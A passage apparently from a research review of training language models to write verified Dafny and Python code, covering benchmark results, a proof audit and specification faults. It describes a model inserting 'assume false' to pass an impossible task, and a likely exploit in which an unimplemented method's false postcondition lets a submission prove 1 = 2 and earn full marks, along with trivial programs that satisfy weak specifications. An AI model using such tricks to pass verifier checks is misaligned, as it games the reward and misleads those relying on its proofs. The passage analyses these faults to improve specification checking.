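Ma and colleagues took their Dafny tasks from DafnyBench, which has human-written specifications. Their other tasks came from *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on real issues in widely used Python projects. Each task includes a specification for a separate Python program that captures the behaviour the repaired project should have. The model writes this program and its proof for Nagini, a Python verifier. The median SWE-Proof specification is 117 lines long, compared with 16 in DafnyBench.

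The table gives results for the largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on held-out tasks, in percent.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code and proof verified | 66.1 | 93.5 |
| SWE-Proof, code and proof verified | 56.3 | 100 |
| SWE-Proof, patch passes the project's withheld tests | 59.6 | 72.5 |

A model trained with a pass-or-fail reward scored only 71.0% on DafnyBench under otherwise identical settings. That reward also required an honest proof, so the comparison measures the value of partial credit. Ma and colleagues report no run without the audit, so their results don't show how often a trained model would alter specifications if it could.

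Part of the gain came from a second model trained only to write proof annotations. It rewrote the annotations in each submission, and the better of the two versions counted. Without the second model, the result on DafnyBench was 88.7%.

The "after" figures are biased somewhat upward because Ma and colleagues picked the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks. It is also unclear how many tasks the perfect score on SWE-Proof covers. Ma and colleagues report 109 held-out tasks, but no whole number out of 109 rounds to 56.3%, or to the 87.5% that the model reached without the second model's help. Both figures would fit 32 tasks (18 and 28 successes). On 32 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 91% would get a perfect score about one time in 20.

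The last row of the table comes from a further round of training, in which the model also had to repair the project itself. Nagini checks only the separate program, so the patch was graded with the project's own tests, which the model never saw. The number of resolved issues rose from 65 to 79 out of 109. Nagini verified 95 of the programs in that final evaluation, so for at least 16 issues the proof succeeded but the patch failed. In each case, the patch may not have matched the verified program, or the specification may have omitted something the tests require. The published totals don't show which.

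### A protected specification can still be wrong

The audit would not have helped with Cowbell Packing. A program that returns 0 leaves the specification unchanged, assumes nothing and meets the only postcondition. Ω would be 1, and the program would earn 3, the highest possible score. A program that calls the farm helper would also earn 3.

Many DafnyBench programs had also failed Zeng and colleagues' equivalence test, so the 93.5% measures how often the model met the given specification, which may allow wrong results.

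Ma and colleagues print one DafnyBench task whose specification is impossible to satisfy. The method `q` takes natural numbers x and y with `y - x > 2` and must return a natural number z such that `x < z*z < y`. No such z exists for x = 4 and y = 8, since 2 squared is 4 and 3 squared is 9. A second method, `strange`, must guarantee that 1 equals 2.

The model determined that `q` could not be implemented. It gave the method a body containing `assume false`, and Dafny accepted the whole program. The proof check detected the assumption, and the submission scored -3. That penalty is right, but the rules also forbid correcting the specification, which is the sensible repair.

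The task seems to have a solution that the audit would accept. As printed, `q` has no body, and Dafny assumes that a method without a body satisfies its postconditions. If the model leaves `q` unchanged and has `strange` call it with 4 and 8, Dafny can derive 1 = 2 from `q`'s impossible postcondition. The comments in the task describe this program, because the original was a classroom exercise about the paradox. The audit ignores gaps that the task's author left, so it would presumably give this submission full marks even though the statement it proves is false.

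Authors can make similar errors in SWE-Proof. Its reference programs contain an average of 0.5 axioms each, and the verifier accepts axioms without proof.

Specifications therefore need scoring before they become training tasks, especially if a language model wrote them, and no single score covers all the faults described here:

| Fault | Example | Wrong-output tests | A check that could expose it |
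|---|---|---|---|
| Weak postcondition | Cowbell Packing | fail | wrong-output tests |
| Leaked solution | farm area | pass | a judge that looks for solutions inside specifications |
| Impossible postcondition | `q` with 4 and 8 | pass | a search for inputs with no permitted output |

The impossible postcondition rejects every output, so it passes every wrong-output test at 4 and 8. A dataset filter that measured only completeness would rate it as highly as a perfect specification.

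Tan's filter relied on one language model's ratings, and the thesis doesn't report how many weak specifications remained afterwards. More thorough checks would be practical, because a fixed specification needs scoring only once. The first APPS run made an estimated 199,662 verifier calls. Running 100 checks on each of its 883 training and held-out specifications would have added 88,300 calls.
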